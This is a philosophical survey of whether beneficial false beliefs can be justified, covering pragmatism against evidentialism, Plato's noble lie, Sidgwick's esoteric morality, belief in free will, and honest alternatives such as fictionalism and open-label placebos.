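Rinard argues that Equal Treatment is simpler than evidentialism, which needs one theory for belief and another for everything else. Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief*, replies that this depends on what "everything else" includes. Rinard's examples are wearing a raincoat, listening to a CD, playing with a dog, mowing the lawn and belonging to the Association. These can be rational or irrational because they are things people do. If someone puts a raincoat on you while you are asleep, wearing it is neither rational nor irrational. Belief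 has more in common with fear, hope and regret. Fear is appropriate if its object is dangerous, and regret if there is something to regret, whether or not the feeling does anyone any good. If belief is likewise appropriate when it is true, evidentialists treat it the same way as the states it most resembles.

Rinard anticipates part of this reply. She suggests extending Equal Treatment to emotions, so that a person should avoid anger even at a real injustice if the anger would only provoke more injustice. That may be sound advice, but the injustice would still merit anger. Singh notes that Stephen Stich proposed something like Equal Treatment in 1990. Singh does not expect to convert pragmatists, but aims to show that they cannot claim simplicity as an advantage, and seems to be right about that.

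Rinard also thinks that evidentialists misjudge a case of hers. Hundreds of miners and their captain are stuck in each of two mines. A billionaire will rescue a team only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has evidence either way. Both try to believe it, but only Captain Merriweather succeeds, so his team lives and Captain Bellwether's team dies. Philosophers who say that the captains should try to believe it, but should not believe it, seem committed to saying that Bellwether did everything he should have done and Merriweather did not, which Rinard thinks is backwards.

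Avni (2021), in *Problems with purely pragmatic belief*, changes the case one step at a time. If the billionaire tossed a coin for each team, nobody would think better of Merriweather because his coin came up heads. Nor would they if each captain took a pill with a 50% chance of producing the belief and his worked. Trying hard to form the belief by a method that may not work is much the same, so captains who try equally hard deserve equal praise. This is convincing about praise, but it is still awkward to say that Merriweather has a belief he should not have when hundreds of people are alive because of it. Avni replies that going against the evidence need not deserve blame, because people have little direct control over their beliefs.

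Avni also objects that Equal Treatment can lead people to ignore information they need. Rinard argues that even if the evidence showed that members of one racial group were more likely to have committed a certain crime, the harm of racial profiling would be a powerful reason for a police officer not to believe it. Avni imagines that the difference exists because grocery shops refuse to serve members of that group, so some of them break in at night, take food and leave money for it. An officer who refused to believe the evidence would have no reason to look for the cause, and the injustice would continue. A defender of Equal Treatment can count this as another bad consequence, but the officer cannot tell how bad it is without taking the evidence seriously.

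Avni's last objection is that Equal Treatment can have contradictory implications. Suppose the billionaire will save the miners only if the captain believes that the number of stars is even and holds no belief that he should hold according to Equal Treatment. The theory then seems to imply both that the captain should hold this belief and that he should not. However, this problem is not specific to pragmatism about belief, because a similar offer would cause trouble for any theory that judges actions by their consequences. For example, the billionaire could require the captain to raise his hand while doing nothing that he should do according to the theory.

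### Combining benefits with evidence

Unlike Rinard, many pragmatists think that evidence and benefits are separate sources of reasons for belief, so they need a way to weigh one against the other. In *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, Berker (2018) argues that any method with plausible results would be hopelessly contrived.

If you have equally good evidence that the number of books in Berker's office is odd and that it is even, you should believe neither and suspend judgment. If Berker instead offers you $1,000 to believe that it is odd and $1,000 to believe that it is even, you may believe either, but you should not suspend judgment, because then you would win nothing. Simply adding up the reasons for each belief would not distinguish these cases.

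A common proposal, which some philosophers attribute to Pascal and James, is that benefits should decide what to believe only when the evidence is tied. Suppose it is tied, and Berker offers you $1,000 to believe that the number is odd and $1,000 to suspend judgment. The proposal permits either, but it seems clear that you should suspend judgment. You still should if believing pays a penny more, but if it pays a million dollars more, you should believe. So the evidence still matters when it is tied, and Berker thinks that how much it matters depends on how strong it is on each side.

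Berker has another argument against views like Rinard's, on which all reasons for belief are practical. Suppose something terrible will happen if you believe a certain claim, and you disbelieve it on strong evidence. Evidence for the claim then builds up until the two sides balance, at which point you should suspend judgment. More evidence then favours believing the claim, but the threat rules that out. Nothing now favours suspending judgment over disbelief, so disbelief becomes permissible again. It is absurd that more evidence for a claim should make it permissible to disbelieve it.

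This follows if the usefulness of evidence amounts to a single reason for whichever attitude the evidence supports. A pragmatist who works with expected values can avoid this result. Let a true belief have a practical value of 1, a false one −2 and suspended judgment 0. When the probability of the claim is 0.1, disbelieving it is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. At 0.5, disbelief is worth −0.5, and at 0.9 it is worth −1.7. Suspending judgment is better than disbelief whenever the probability is above 1/3. The same method gives Berker's verdicts about the penny and the million dollars, provided that the risk of being wrong about the number of books outweighs the benefit of a penny. It may well not, since hardly anything depends on how many books Berker owns. Equal Treatment would then let you believe that the number is odd in return for a penny, and evidentialists will object to it for that reason.

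In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal defends the middle position that benefits are genuine reasons for belief but rarely settle what a person ought to believe now. You may have good reasons to be free of debt, for example, but you cannot respond by simply becoming debt-free, so they give you reasons to do things that will clear the debt. Similarly, Smith's comfort is a reason for him to have the belief, and therefore to seek out optimists. But when he looks at his scan and asks what to think, he can respond directly only to reasons that bear on the truth.

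Following Quanbeck and Worsnip, Fogal allows an exception when the evidence permits a person either to believe or to suspend judgment. For example, a man who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception smelling of wine that another guest spilled on his sleeve. His wife's evidence may permit but not require her to conclude that he has been drinking, and she can suspend judgment for now for his sake. Like James's argument, this exception applies only when the evidence leaves the question open, so it does not cover Smith. Fogal's advice to Smith is nearly the same as Shah's. They disagree about whether Smith's comfort is a reason for the belief or only for bringing it about, but it is hard to see how settling this would change what he would do.

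### Knowing why one believes

Rinard thinks Smith could go on believing in a cure while knowing that he believed in it only because the belief helped him sleep, since people do similar things. Some religious believers admit that the evidence does not support their faith. A man with a phobia may be convinced that his plane will crash, though he knows the evidence shows that flying is very safe. A philosopher may be a firm Kantian while knowing that she would have become a consequentialist if a different university had offered her more money. Rinard also cites the philosopher Roger White, who remembers deciding as a small child that there were no monsters under his bed, because believing this would make his life easier.

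Most of these people differ from Smith in important ways. The man with the phobia keeps his belief because he cannot get rid of it, and it does not comfort him. The Kantian has arguments for her view, however she came across them. White's belief was true, and he could have looked under the bed. The religious believers are most like Smith, but they do not usually face evidence as decisive as a scan. Smith would have to concede that all the evidence is against him and still be confident enough of recovery to sleep. Perhaps some people can do this, but, as in Williams's argument, remembering why he held the belief would tend to undermine it, and he would then lose the comfort it gave him.

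Rinard describes ways around the problem. A driver who sees a police car slows down to avoid a fine, and pressing the brake is only her means of slowing down. Similarly, a person might read encouraging books until she forms a belief. The evidence in the books is her means of forming it, but her reason for believing is still the benefit. She might even forget that reason, as someone who puts on music to calm down may become so absorbed that he forgets why he put it on.

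Forgetting would solve Smith's problem, but it would also prevent him from noticing when the belief was no longer worth having. The woman with heart disease should give up her comforting belief if the chance that she will skip treatment rises above one third. But once she really believes her heart is sound, she will think skipping treatment will do her no harm and see no reason to work out the chance again.

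### Defending pragmatism by its benefits

If benefits are reasons for belief, they are presumably reasons for believing in pragmatism too. *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* complains that philosophers have held the debate on evidentialist terms, by looking for arguments that one view or the other is true. The paper instead adds up what pragmatists gain. Take the *n* occasions on which evidence and benefits favour different beliefs. On each occasion *i*, let *B*ᵢ be the value of forming the more beneficial belief and *E*ᵢ the value of forming the belief that the evidence supports. Pragmatists form the beneficial belief and evidentialists do not, so the pragmatist's total advantage is

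(*B*₁ − *E*₁) + … + (*B*ₙ − *E*ₙ)

Every term in the sum is positive, because the beneficial belief is by definition the one worth more. According to the paper, only something very odd could outweigh the sum, such as a billionaire who pays people to be evidentialists.

The sum assumes that pragmatists succeed in forming the beliefs that would benefit them. A pragmatist who underestimates the risks, or who cannot sustain a belief he knows to be merely comforting, will gain less and may do worse than someone who follows the evidence. The paper mentions that pragmatism might defeat itself in this way but does not examine the possibility.

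For people who are undecided, the paper proposes a formula. They should be evidentialists only if

Pr(evidentialism) × *L* > Pr(pragmatism) × *U*

Here *L* measures how strongly the evidence favours evidentialism over pragmatism, and *U* is the value of believing in pragmatism divided by the value of believing in evidentialism. But *U* depends on where zero is set on the scale of value. If the two beliefs are worth 10 and 5, *U* is 2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the difference unchanged but lowers *U* to about 1.05. The paper notes that the scale needs adjusting but does not pursue the point.

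The paper also compares the cases in which each view implies that people should not believe it. Evidentialism implies this if the evidence supports pragmatism, and pragmatism implies it if the billionaire pays people enough to reject pragmatism. The paper considers this worse for evidentialism, since evidence for pragmatism indicates that evidentialism is false, whereas a bribe is not evidence against pragmatism. That is correct, but it helps the evidentialist's case. If a bribe has no bearing on which view is true, neither do a pragmatist's total gains from a belief, and people who ask whether comfort is a reason to believe usually want to know which view is true.

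## The view that a society may be given useful falsehoods

Once Smith holds a comforting belief, he can no longer see it as merely comforting, so he is badly placed to judge when to give it up. In a society, the citizens can hold a belief while the rulers know what it is for. No citizen then has to deceive himself, and the rulers can still notice when the belief starts to do harm. Philosophers use the term "noble lie" for a falsehood that people in authority spread for the good of those who are meant to believe it. The name comes from Plato's *Republic*, a fourth-century BC dialogue about an ideal city.

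### The myth of the metals

Socrates, the main speaker, wants to persuade the citizens that their upbringing was a kind of dream, and that they spent those years under the earth, where they and their weapons and tools were being made, until the earth, their mother, sent them up. They must therefore defend the land as they would a mother, and treat one another as brothers. In the second half of the story, a god has mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who assist them, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually, but not always, have the same metal as their parents, so the god commands the rulers to watch above all for the metals in the young. If their own child has iron or bronze in its soul, they must send it without pity to join the craftsmen or farmers, and if a farmer's child has gold or silver, they must promote it. According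 to an oracle, the city will fall when someone of iron or bronze guards it.

Barney (2022), in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie' (Plato, Republic 414b7-5d1)*, reads Plato's noble lie as a way to stop a ruling class from favouring its own children, which would put the wrong people in charge and ruin the city. Barney points out that Socrates hopes to persuade the rulers and soldiers first, and the rest of the city afterwards. The story also leads up to a command that only rulers can carry out. Many readers instead take the story to be for the farmers and craftsmen, who cannot follow the arguments for rule by philosophers and so need another reason to obey. Rowett, in *Democracy relies on lies and necessary fictions*, recounts Karl Popper's 1945 view that the *Republic* recommended totalitarian rule by a privileged group that kept the workers down with lies.

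Plato approved of only some useful falsehoods. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates compares useful lies to drugs, which only doctors should prescribe. He also describes a "true falsehood", which is always harmful. Baima (2017), in *Republic 382a–d*, takes this to be a false belief about how to live, and argues that for Plato a lie does good only if it helps people keep true beliefs about how to live. If so, the myth is acceptable because it leads citizens to the true belief that they should care for one another and give each job to whoever can do it best.

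Scholars disagree about whether the rulers believe the myth. On the usual view they know that it is false. Rowett (2015), in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, argues that they come to see it as a metaphor for something true. On this reading, the "birth" in the story is the moment when young people finish their education and become adult citizens. Until then they have known only fine stories and examples, without the philosophy that explains them. Plato elsewhere describes people in that condition as dreaming and compares them to prisoners in a cave, so a philosopher who has left the cave can agree that she was once underground. Barney also reads the story as a metaphor but, since Socrates calls it a lie, looks for something in it that is false even when read that way. Barney finds this in the claim that nature makes the citizens kin, when the city's own customs, including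 this story, bind them together. Barney suggests that the rulers' attitude lies somewhere between fully believing the story and merely acting on it.

The text supports Barney and Rowett on who should hear the myth first. It is less clear on who comes to believe it, since Socrates's companion says the first generation never will, though their descendants might. The plan has a problem whether or not the rulers believe the story. If they do, nobody is left to notice when it stops being useful. If they don't, they have no reason to fear a god's command when their own child turns out to be bronze.

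### Myths for modern societies

The French social theorist Georges Sorel defended myths in *Reflections on Violence* (1908), though he did not have rulers in mind. His example was the general strike, in which all workers would stop work at once and bring down capitalism. He called this a myth, meaning a set of images that let workers feel their whole struggle at once and made them ready to act. He did not predict that the strike would happen as they pictured it. The first Christians expected Christ to return within their lifetimes, and Sorel thought their movement gained from this expectation even though it was not fulfilled. He wrote that a myth must be judged as "a means of acting on the present" and that it makes no sense to ask how accurately it describes the future.

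Sorel is unusual in openly judging myths by a standard that does not depend on their truth. He thought people could refute a utopia by comparing its details with real institutions, but could not refute a myth. This protects his myth of the general strike from economists' objections, but it protects any other rousing story equally well. In October 1922, a few days before he took power, Benito Mussolini told a crowd in Naples that the fascists had created a myth, that it did not need to be a reality, and that the myth was the nation. He counted Sorel among his influences. Sorel could answer that he judged myths by the quality of the action they inspired, and that he admired discipline and courage, not conquest. But to apply that test he would need a moral view that was not itself a myth, and an accurate account of what the believers had done.

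The American philosopher Loyal Rue proposed a noble lie for everyone in *By the Grace of Guile* (1994), which Gilbert (1994) reviews in *Testing the Truth of the Noble Lie*. Rue accepts nihilism, the view that the universe has no meaning and no values are objective. He thinks this truth is monstrous and that people need a lie to protect them from it. Plants, insects and mammals all survive partly by deceiving others, and Rue argues that people likewise need some deception and self-deception to stay mentally whole and to live together. In his view, most beliefs that help us are true, but a small class are "adaptive falsehoods", and truth is only a means, to be given up when a falsehood serves better.

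Gilbert objects that Rue fails to distinguish competition from cooperation. An insect that looks like a twig gains by deceiving a bird, but people who work together depend on trust, which deception destroys. Gilbert also doubts that a myth can hold a community together if its members regard it as a noble lie. A defender could reply that members who grow up with the myth need not regard it as a lie, which is what Socrates's companion says about later generations. But someone would still have to teach it to the first children while knowing it was false. Rue's nihilism creates a further difficulty, because if no values are objective, then survival and social harmony are not objectively valuable, and Rue can recommend the lie only to people who already want what it would bring.

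Edis and Boudry (2019), in *Truth and Consequences*, argue more modestly from the burdens of acquiring and holding beliefs. They distinguish false beliefs that a rational person may excuse from those worth defending because they benefit the believer. They find the most likely examples of the second kind in nationalism and religion, where a shared falsehood may keep a community together and believing the truth can leave a person worse off. For example, a villager who stops believing that the local saint protects the harvest may lose friends, customers and any chance of marrying a neighbour. Edis and Boudry concede that deliberately embracing a falsehood is paradoxical and that a fully reflective standard of rationality would still forbid it, but they reply that people who tried to meet such a standard would have to give up a great deal.

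This is a good reason for the villager not to go looking for doubts, but a weaker reason for the village to keep the belief, because much of what she would lose depends on her neighbours still believing. If everyone stopped believing at once, nobody would refuse to trade with her over the saint. The village might lose something else, such as a festival that brings everyone together, but that claim needs its own evidence.

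John Stuart Mill doubted that religious belief was responsible for the good conduct attributed to it. In "Utility of Religion", an essay published in 1874 after his death, he complained that defending religion as useful means asking unbelievers for a "well meant hypocrisy". He argued that moral rules get their power mainly from early education, authority and public opinion, and that religion seems powerful because it usually has all three on its side. To separate the influence of religion from that of public opinion, he compared the oaths people took before God in court, at the customs house and on entering a university. Public opinion condemned lying in court, and witnesses took that oath seriously. People cared much less about the other oaths, and otherwise honourable men routinely broke them, even though they had also sworn these before God. Mill added that attributing moral rules to a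 supernatural origin does harm, because it makes even the mistaken ones sacred and so prevents anyone from correcting them.

Defenders of religion can reply that the oaths show only that belief is not enough by itself. Belief may still add something to public opinion, and it may have helped to form that opinion, so that unbelievers live by habits that came from their grandparents' faith. Mill partly agreed. He thought that supernatural belief had done great service in early societies, but that morality no longer needed it. His example of the oaths cannot settle whether morality still needs belief, because nearly all of the men who broke them lived among believers. Settling it would require evidence of how people behave when they lose the belief and everything else stays the same.

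### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave the view its most careful theoretical defence in a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which the course handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints. Sidgwick says that rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises generally make people happier, but a utilitarian will sometimes see that an exception would do more good. Everyone in a community of enlightened utilitarians could safely know about such exceptions, but people in an actual community might misapply them or lose respect for the rule. A utilitarian must therefore consider who will learn of his advice or example. Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do and privately recommend "what it would not be right to advocate openly". Philosophers call this doctrine esoteric morality. Sidgwick saw that the doctrine applies to itself,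 and thought it best for most people to go on believing that secrecy can never make an action right.

Sidgwick himself was more scrupulous than this might suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he resigned his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the articles of the Church of England. But he also stopped attacking the church in public, apparently because he thought the attacks would not make people happier. Like Jones with her patient, he was more willing to leave a false belief unchallenged than to assert one.

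*Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer 2013), the Polish version of a 2010 paper, defends Sidgwick with examples. Suppose well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare. If philosophers said so publicly, most people might decide that morality was hopeless and give nothing, whereas a standard of 10% of income might raise much more. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, should then advocate 10%, give more herself, and tell the truth to a friend who would live up to it. In another example, a soldier with two small children deserts, for which the penalty is life imprisonment, and only one or two trustworthy people know. His general posts him behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If other fathers heard of this, the army might fall apart, so the general acts rightly only if nobody else finds out.

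The hardest example is a surgeon who could kill one patient during a delicate operation, without anyone suspecting, and use his organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that she would be right to do so if secrecy were perfect and she would never be tempted to do it again in a riskier case. They think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it, because real surgeons can never be sure that these conditions hold. Most readers will see the example as a reason to reject consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a consequentialist should want the public to feel this way, because a public that approved of such killings would be dangerous. This explains why people might recoil even if consequentialism were true, but it doesn't support the theory, since people would also recoil if it were false.

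A more practical problem is that once people know a moral adviser believes in esoteric morality, they have more difficulty telling whether he is being candid. After a debate with Singer, the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that Singer had proposed giving about 10% of income, far less than he had once demanded. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good. Walker asked Singer about this in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*. Singer agreed that promoting 10% would be an example of esoteric morality if it raised the most money, and said that he would tell anyone who thought it through to give more. He added that he had not endorsed that figure in recent years and preferred a sliding scale that rises to a third of income. Singer may have been entirely candid in both the debate and the interview.

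### Rulers and the ruled

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's doctrine "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern, exempt themselves from those rules, and discuss the real reasons only with one another. Singer told Walker that the colonial attitude is objectionable, but that esoteric morality does not require it. The general who spares the deserter, for example, does not think he belongs to a superior race.

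De Lazari-Radek and Singer nevertheless concede much of what worried Williams. Officials who hide their reasons cannot ask the people affected what they think, and will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. Elites generally find it easy to justify their own privileges. They also mention the trust that a shared moral code creates, the need to teach morality to children in public, and most people's wish not to be deceived by politicians and doctors. They conclude that consequentialists should be open in most cases, and Brad Hooker notes this concession in his reply, *Publicity in morality*. As consequentialists, De Lazari-Radek and Singer can count all these dangers against a lie, but the officials who would do the counting tend to misjudge in their own favour.

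Walker could think only of noble lies that had gone wrong. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Surgeon General told the public that masks did not work, possibly to save supplies for medical staff. It is not certain that this was a lie, but Walker believes that it reduced trust in institutions. Walker also points out that successful noble lies may have stayed hidden, so the known examples may make the practice look worse than it is. This is a fair point, but it also means that nobody can cite a record of success in the practice's favour.

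### The publicity condition

Some philosophers reject secret principles altogether. They accept a publicity condition, which requires that a moral or political principle could be stated openly to the people it governs. Immanuel Kant proposed a version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle would defeat itself once made public. For example, a ruler who announced that he would break treaties whenever it suited him would soon find nobody willing to sign them. Kant added that passing the test does not make an action right, because a sufficiently powerful ruler can announce his wicked plans and still carry them out. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would choose to live under if they knew that everyone would know them. He explicitly rules out Plato's noble lie and the promotion of a religion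 by people who don't believe in it but want to support a society.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that whether an act can be right only if it stays secret is a moral question, which needs an argument and can't be settled by defining morality as a public code. They accept a different test, that one must be willing for anyone else to do the same in relevantly similar circumstances. The general can pass this test, because the similar circumstances include the secrecy.

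They also argue that many of their opponents need secrets too. Hooker holds that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, but he allows them to break a rule to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine an army of very stupid soldiers who can defend their country only if they believe they must never leave their posts without orders. One brilliant soldier sees that his platoon's position is hopeless and runs. When a television crew asks him why, an honest answer would weaken the rule on which the country depends, so he may have to lie to prevent a disaster. This is a good objection to Hooker's claim that his theory excludes such duplicity from the start. But the example justifies a lie in an emergency, while a founding myth is meant to last for generations.

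*Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (Voiron and Puumala, 2025) defends something closer to a standing policy, in which consequentialists promote "faux principles", such as a duty to cut one's emissions whether or not it makes a difference. The policy is a response to consequentialists who think that one person's emissions make no expected difference to the harm from climate change, so that a pleasant Sunday drive is permissible. If everyone reasons this way, the result is terrible. The policy rules out misstating the scientific facts, because that might damage trust in science. Voiron and Puumala admit that their view could allow someone to preach restraint and then secretly fly to a distant island for a holiday.

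Voiron and Puumala reply to Rawls that publicity may matter mainly where the state coerces people, and that a practice can be publicly justified even if its details are secret, as with intelligence agencies. The comparison is helpful, but citizens who authorise an intelligence agency know roughly what it hides. Citizens who authorised faux principles would be agreeing to be misled about their own duties, without knowing which duties. Voiron and Puumala think this would not matter because nobody can tell a faux principle from a sincere one, but for the same reason a suspicious listener might discount the sincere ones.

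### Whether a secret theory can be justified

Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, thinks that the usual objections fail against a determined consequentialist, who judges everything by its results. A consequentialist can agree that deception and elitism are usually wrong and still allow exceptions. The objection that it is unfair to blame people for breaking principles nobody told them about also fails, because a consequentialist can decide not to blame them. An appeal to Clifford's duty not to suppress evidence fails too, since moral duties may outweigh it.

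Cholbi's own objection is that a moral theory hidden from the people it governs lacks part of its justification, which depends on evidence from those people. Any moral theory that people live by benefits some of them and burdens others, and the theory is justified only if that distribution is. People who bear a burden, such as childbirth or the death of a comrade in battle, have evidence about how heavy it is that nobody else can fully obtain. Theorists must therefore consult them, even though they can be wrong, as Dickens's Scrooge is when he finds ordinary moral demands excessive. The people consulted need to see the whole theory because, if they find their burdens unreasonable, the fault could be in any part of it, including its account of what is valuable.

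A defender of secrecy will say that the rulers could ask people about their burdens without showing them the theory. Similarly, a drug company asks patients how bad their nausea is but does not ask them to check the chemistry. Cholbi considers a similar reply and answers that once the rulers admit that people's judgments of their burdens matter, they have no good reason to ignore what those people think about the rest of the theory. That does not seem to follow, because knowing how nausea feels gives a patient no special insight into chemistry.

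Cholbi's argument is stronger against a lie that alters the testimony itself. If a farmer in Plato's city believes that a god put iron in his soul, he may report that farming suits him and that he has no complaint. The rulers would then be relying on an answer they had helped to produce, and they would have to tell him the truth before they could learn how heavy his burden was.

Ben Eggleston argues that nearly every moral theory breaks the publicity condition, because nearly every theory tells people to avert disasters, and averting one might require some of them to stop reasoning from the theory. Cholbi replies that people could openly agree to this in advance, much as a constitution can provide for its own partial suspension in a crisis. This reply works if people only have to stop using the theory for a while, but not if they have to stop believing it.

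### Protecting belief in free will

Most noble lies are hard to test, but psychologists have run experiments on one modern candidate, the belief in free will. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), the philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people ultimately responsible for what they do. He thinks most people believe they have it, and that this illusion supports moral effort, remorse and self-respect. He thinks it would be dangerous to dispel the illusion, but he does not want a government to invent anything, since the illusion already exists. Other philosophers deny that the belief is an illusion, but if losing it makes people behave badly, there is a case for protecting it whether or not it is true.

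Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) seemed to find this effect in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. In their first experiment, 30 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that either described free will as an illusion or was neutral. They then did 20 arithmetic problems. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 for the others. In the second experiment, about 120 students read statements that were for free will, against it, or neutral. Some of them then marked their own answers to a test, shredded the answer sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read the statements against free will took more money.

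The results attracted much attention, but later researchers had trouble repeating them. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group that repeated about a hundred published psychology experiments, reported that it had rerun the first of these studies with 58 participants, nearly twice the original number, and found only a small difference that was not statistically significant. Thomas Nadelhoffer, Jason Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five studies with about 2,500 participants in all. They largely failed to reproduce the effect on cheating, and found it harder than expected to change what people believed about free will.

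Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2023). Material against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average reader's belief below that of about 61% of people in the comparison groups. Belief in determinism rose by 0.17 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that these changes in belief affected how people behaved.

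Smilansky's defenders can fairly object that the experiments changed people's opinions only slightly and for a few minutes, so they do not rule out serious harm from a deep and lasting loss of belief in free will across a society. But the experiments were the best direct evidence for such harm, and the effect mostly disappeared in larger and more careful studies. The small shifts also weaken the case for protecting the belief, because if reading Crick barely changes people's minds, philosophers who openly call the belief false probably pose little danger to it.

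### What a defender would have to show

Suppose a government still wanted to discourage public discussion of the arguments against free will. It would first need evidence that belief in free will itself prevents wrongdoing, and Mill's oaths show how easily one can credit a belief with the effects of laws, habits and reputation. Good evidence might come from a study that spent several years comparing people who lost the belief with similar people who kept it. The government would also have to rule out honest ways of getting the same result. It could teach that people can fairly be held responsible for what they do deliberately, even if their choices have causes. If that prevented as much wrongdoing, the deception would be unjustified.

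Even if a lie had a real benefit and no honest substitute, someone would have to choose it and decide when to end it. The officials in charge could not publish their evaluation without exposing the lie, so nobody outside could check it, and many of them would have careers that depended on the lie's success. Plato took this difficulty more seriously than most later defenders. His philosophers may not rule until they are fifty, after decades of training and testing, and Socrates forbids the guardians to own land, houses or money. He would tell them that they do not need human gold because they already have divine gold in their souls, so even in Plato's city the rulers' honesty depends partly on their believing the myth.

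## The view that the benefit can be had without the false belief

Philosophers who hold the fourth position think that people can often get the benefit without the false belief. Sometimes people can accept the same story without believing it, and sometimes an honest source of comfort or motivation will work just as well. Arguments for a useful falsehood usually leave out these options and compare it with doing nothing. Jones imagines that Smith will either believe in a cure or lie awake, and a ruler imagines that the citizens will either believe in the myth of the metals or fight one another.

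### Using a claim as if it were true

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger worked out the idea of acceptance at length in *The Philosophy of 'As if'* (1911). He distinguished hypotheses, which scientists put forward as possibly true and try to verify, from fictions, which people know to be false and use because they work. To find the area of a circle, for example, one can treat it as if it were a polygon with a vast number of tiny sides. The area of a regular polygon is half its perimeter multiplied by the distance from its centre to a side. For a circle of radius *r*, the perimeter becomes 2π*r* and the distance becomes *r*, so the area is

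½ × 2π*r* × *r* = π*r*²

A calculation that treats a circle as a polygon can give the correct answer, even though no circle is a polygon. Vaihinger found similar fictions in physics and law, and he thought religious ideas could work in the same way. A person could live as if God were watching without asserting that God exists.

The mathematician who uses a fiction deceives nobody, including herself, and can check her answer by other means. Someone who lives as if God were watching need not deceive anybody either. But he hopes the fiction will make him braver or kinder, and he cannot calculate whether he could have become so without it.

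Vaihinger also noticed that people find it uncomfortable to rely on a claim without believing it, so they tend to treat the fiction as a hypothesis and then as a dogma. He offered acting as if a claim were true as a substitute for belief, but Pascal thought that acting this way could produce belief. A person who wants the benefits of a practice without the false belief may therefore have to remind himself now and then that he does not believe it.

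### Practising a religion without believing it

Religious fictionalists hold that a person can take part in a religion, and gain much of what it offers, without believing its doctrines. Some think many worshippers already do this, while others only recommend it. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued in 1955 that a Christian who professes his faith is mainly declaring that he intends to live a life of love. The Christian connects this intention with the Christian stories, which help him keep to it, but he need not think they are true. More recently, Robin Le Poidevin has compared worship to make-believe. People weep at the death of Anna Karenina although they know she never lived, so the story of the Resurrection might move a congregation in a similar way.

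Fictionalism would help the villager who doubts her local saint, because she can keep going to the festival and enjoy the procession for its own sake. But if a neighbour asks whether she believes in the saint, she has to either lie or admit her doubt and risk losing her friends and customers. Fictionalism is easier in a congregation where nobody asks, or where many members have openly given up the doctrines.

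The comparison with novels also suggests a limit, since a reader who weeps for Anna Karenina closes the book and returns to ordinary life. The effects of worship may last longer, because people repeat it every week among friends and tie it to births and funerals. But a believer who gives up a career because she thinks God has called her relies on the doctrine in a way that few readers rely on a novel. A fictionalist might make the same sacrifice, but she would probably need another reason.

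### Looking for another way

In *The Third Alternative*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers the claim that parents should let children believe in Santa Claus because the belief gives them a sense of wonder and makes them behave. He argues that even if it does both, that only shows the belief is better than nothing. Parents could instead inspire wonder by taking children to a rocket launch or giving them science fiction, and he recalls research in which praise produced more reliable good behaviour than bribes.

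*The Third Alternative* also offers an explanation of why people overlook such options. Someone who wants to help children is pleased to hear of a better method, but someone who wants to justify a lie he already tells sees it as a threat, and he stops searching once he has found some benefit in the lie. Yudkowsky recommends spending five minutes by the clock looking for alternatives, and says that noble liars never work out the best new lie but keep the one they started with. Plato is a counterexample, since Socrates composes the myth of the metals for a city that does not yet exist. Yudkowsky's suspicion is still reasonable when a church defends its own doctrines as useful. But someone with bad motives for not searching may still be right that no better option existed.

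In the comments on the essay, Robin Hanson said he had spent five minutes trying to think of a better noble lie than Santa and had failed, because Santa serves several related goals at once. But Yudkowsky had asked for a better policy rather than a better lie, and parents can use one honest method for wonder and another for behaviour. Kaj Sotala objected that parents can both take the children to the launch and tell them about Santa. Yudkowsky answered that time is limited, and that an option without the lie's drawbacks will usually replace the lie.

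Sotala is right that benefits can add up, but a defender of the lie can count only the benefit that the lie adds. If the launch and the novels already supply most of the wonder, Santa adds only a little, and that little must outweigh the harm of lying. Applying this test to a real case requires knowing how much of the benefit an honest method can supply, which researchers have measured for placebos.

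### Pills that patients know to be inert

The placebo long seemed a clear case of a benefit that depends on a false belief. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher held that a placebo works only "as long as it is not detected as a placebo" (quoted in Haas, Ongaro and colleagues, 2022, *Patients' experiences treated with open-label placebo versus double-blind placebo*). Many doctors seem to have agreed with him. In a survey of 679 American specialists, about half said they regularly prescribed placebos (cited in Ballou, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2017, *Open-label versus double-blind placebo treatment in irritable bowel syndrome*). Most of these were real drugs that the doctors did not expect to act on the patient's symptoms, and the doctors rarely told the patients so.

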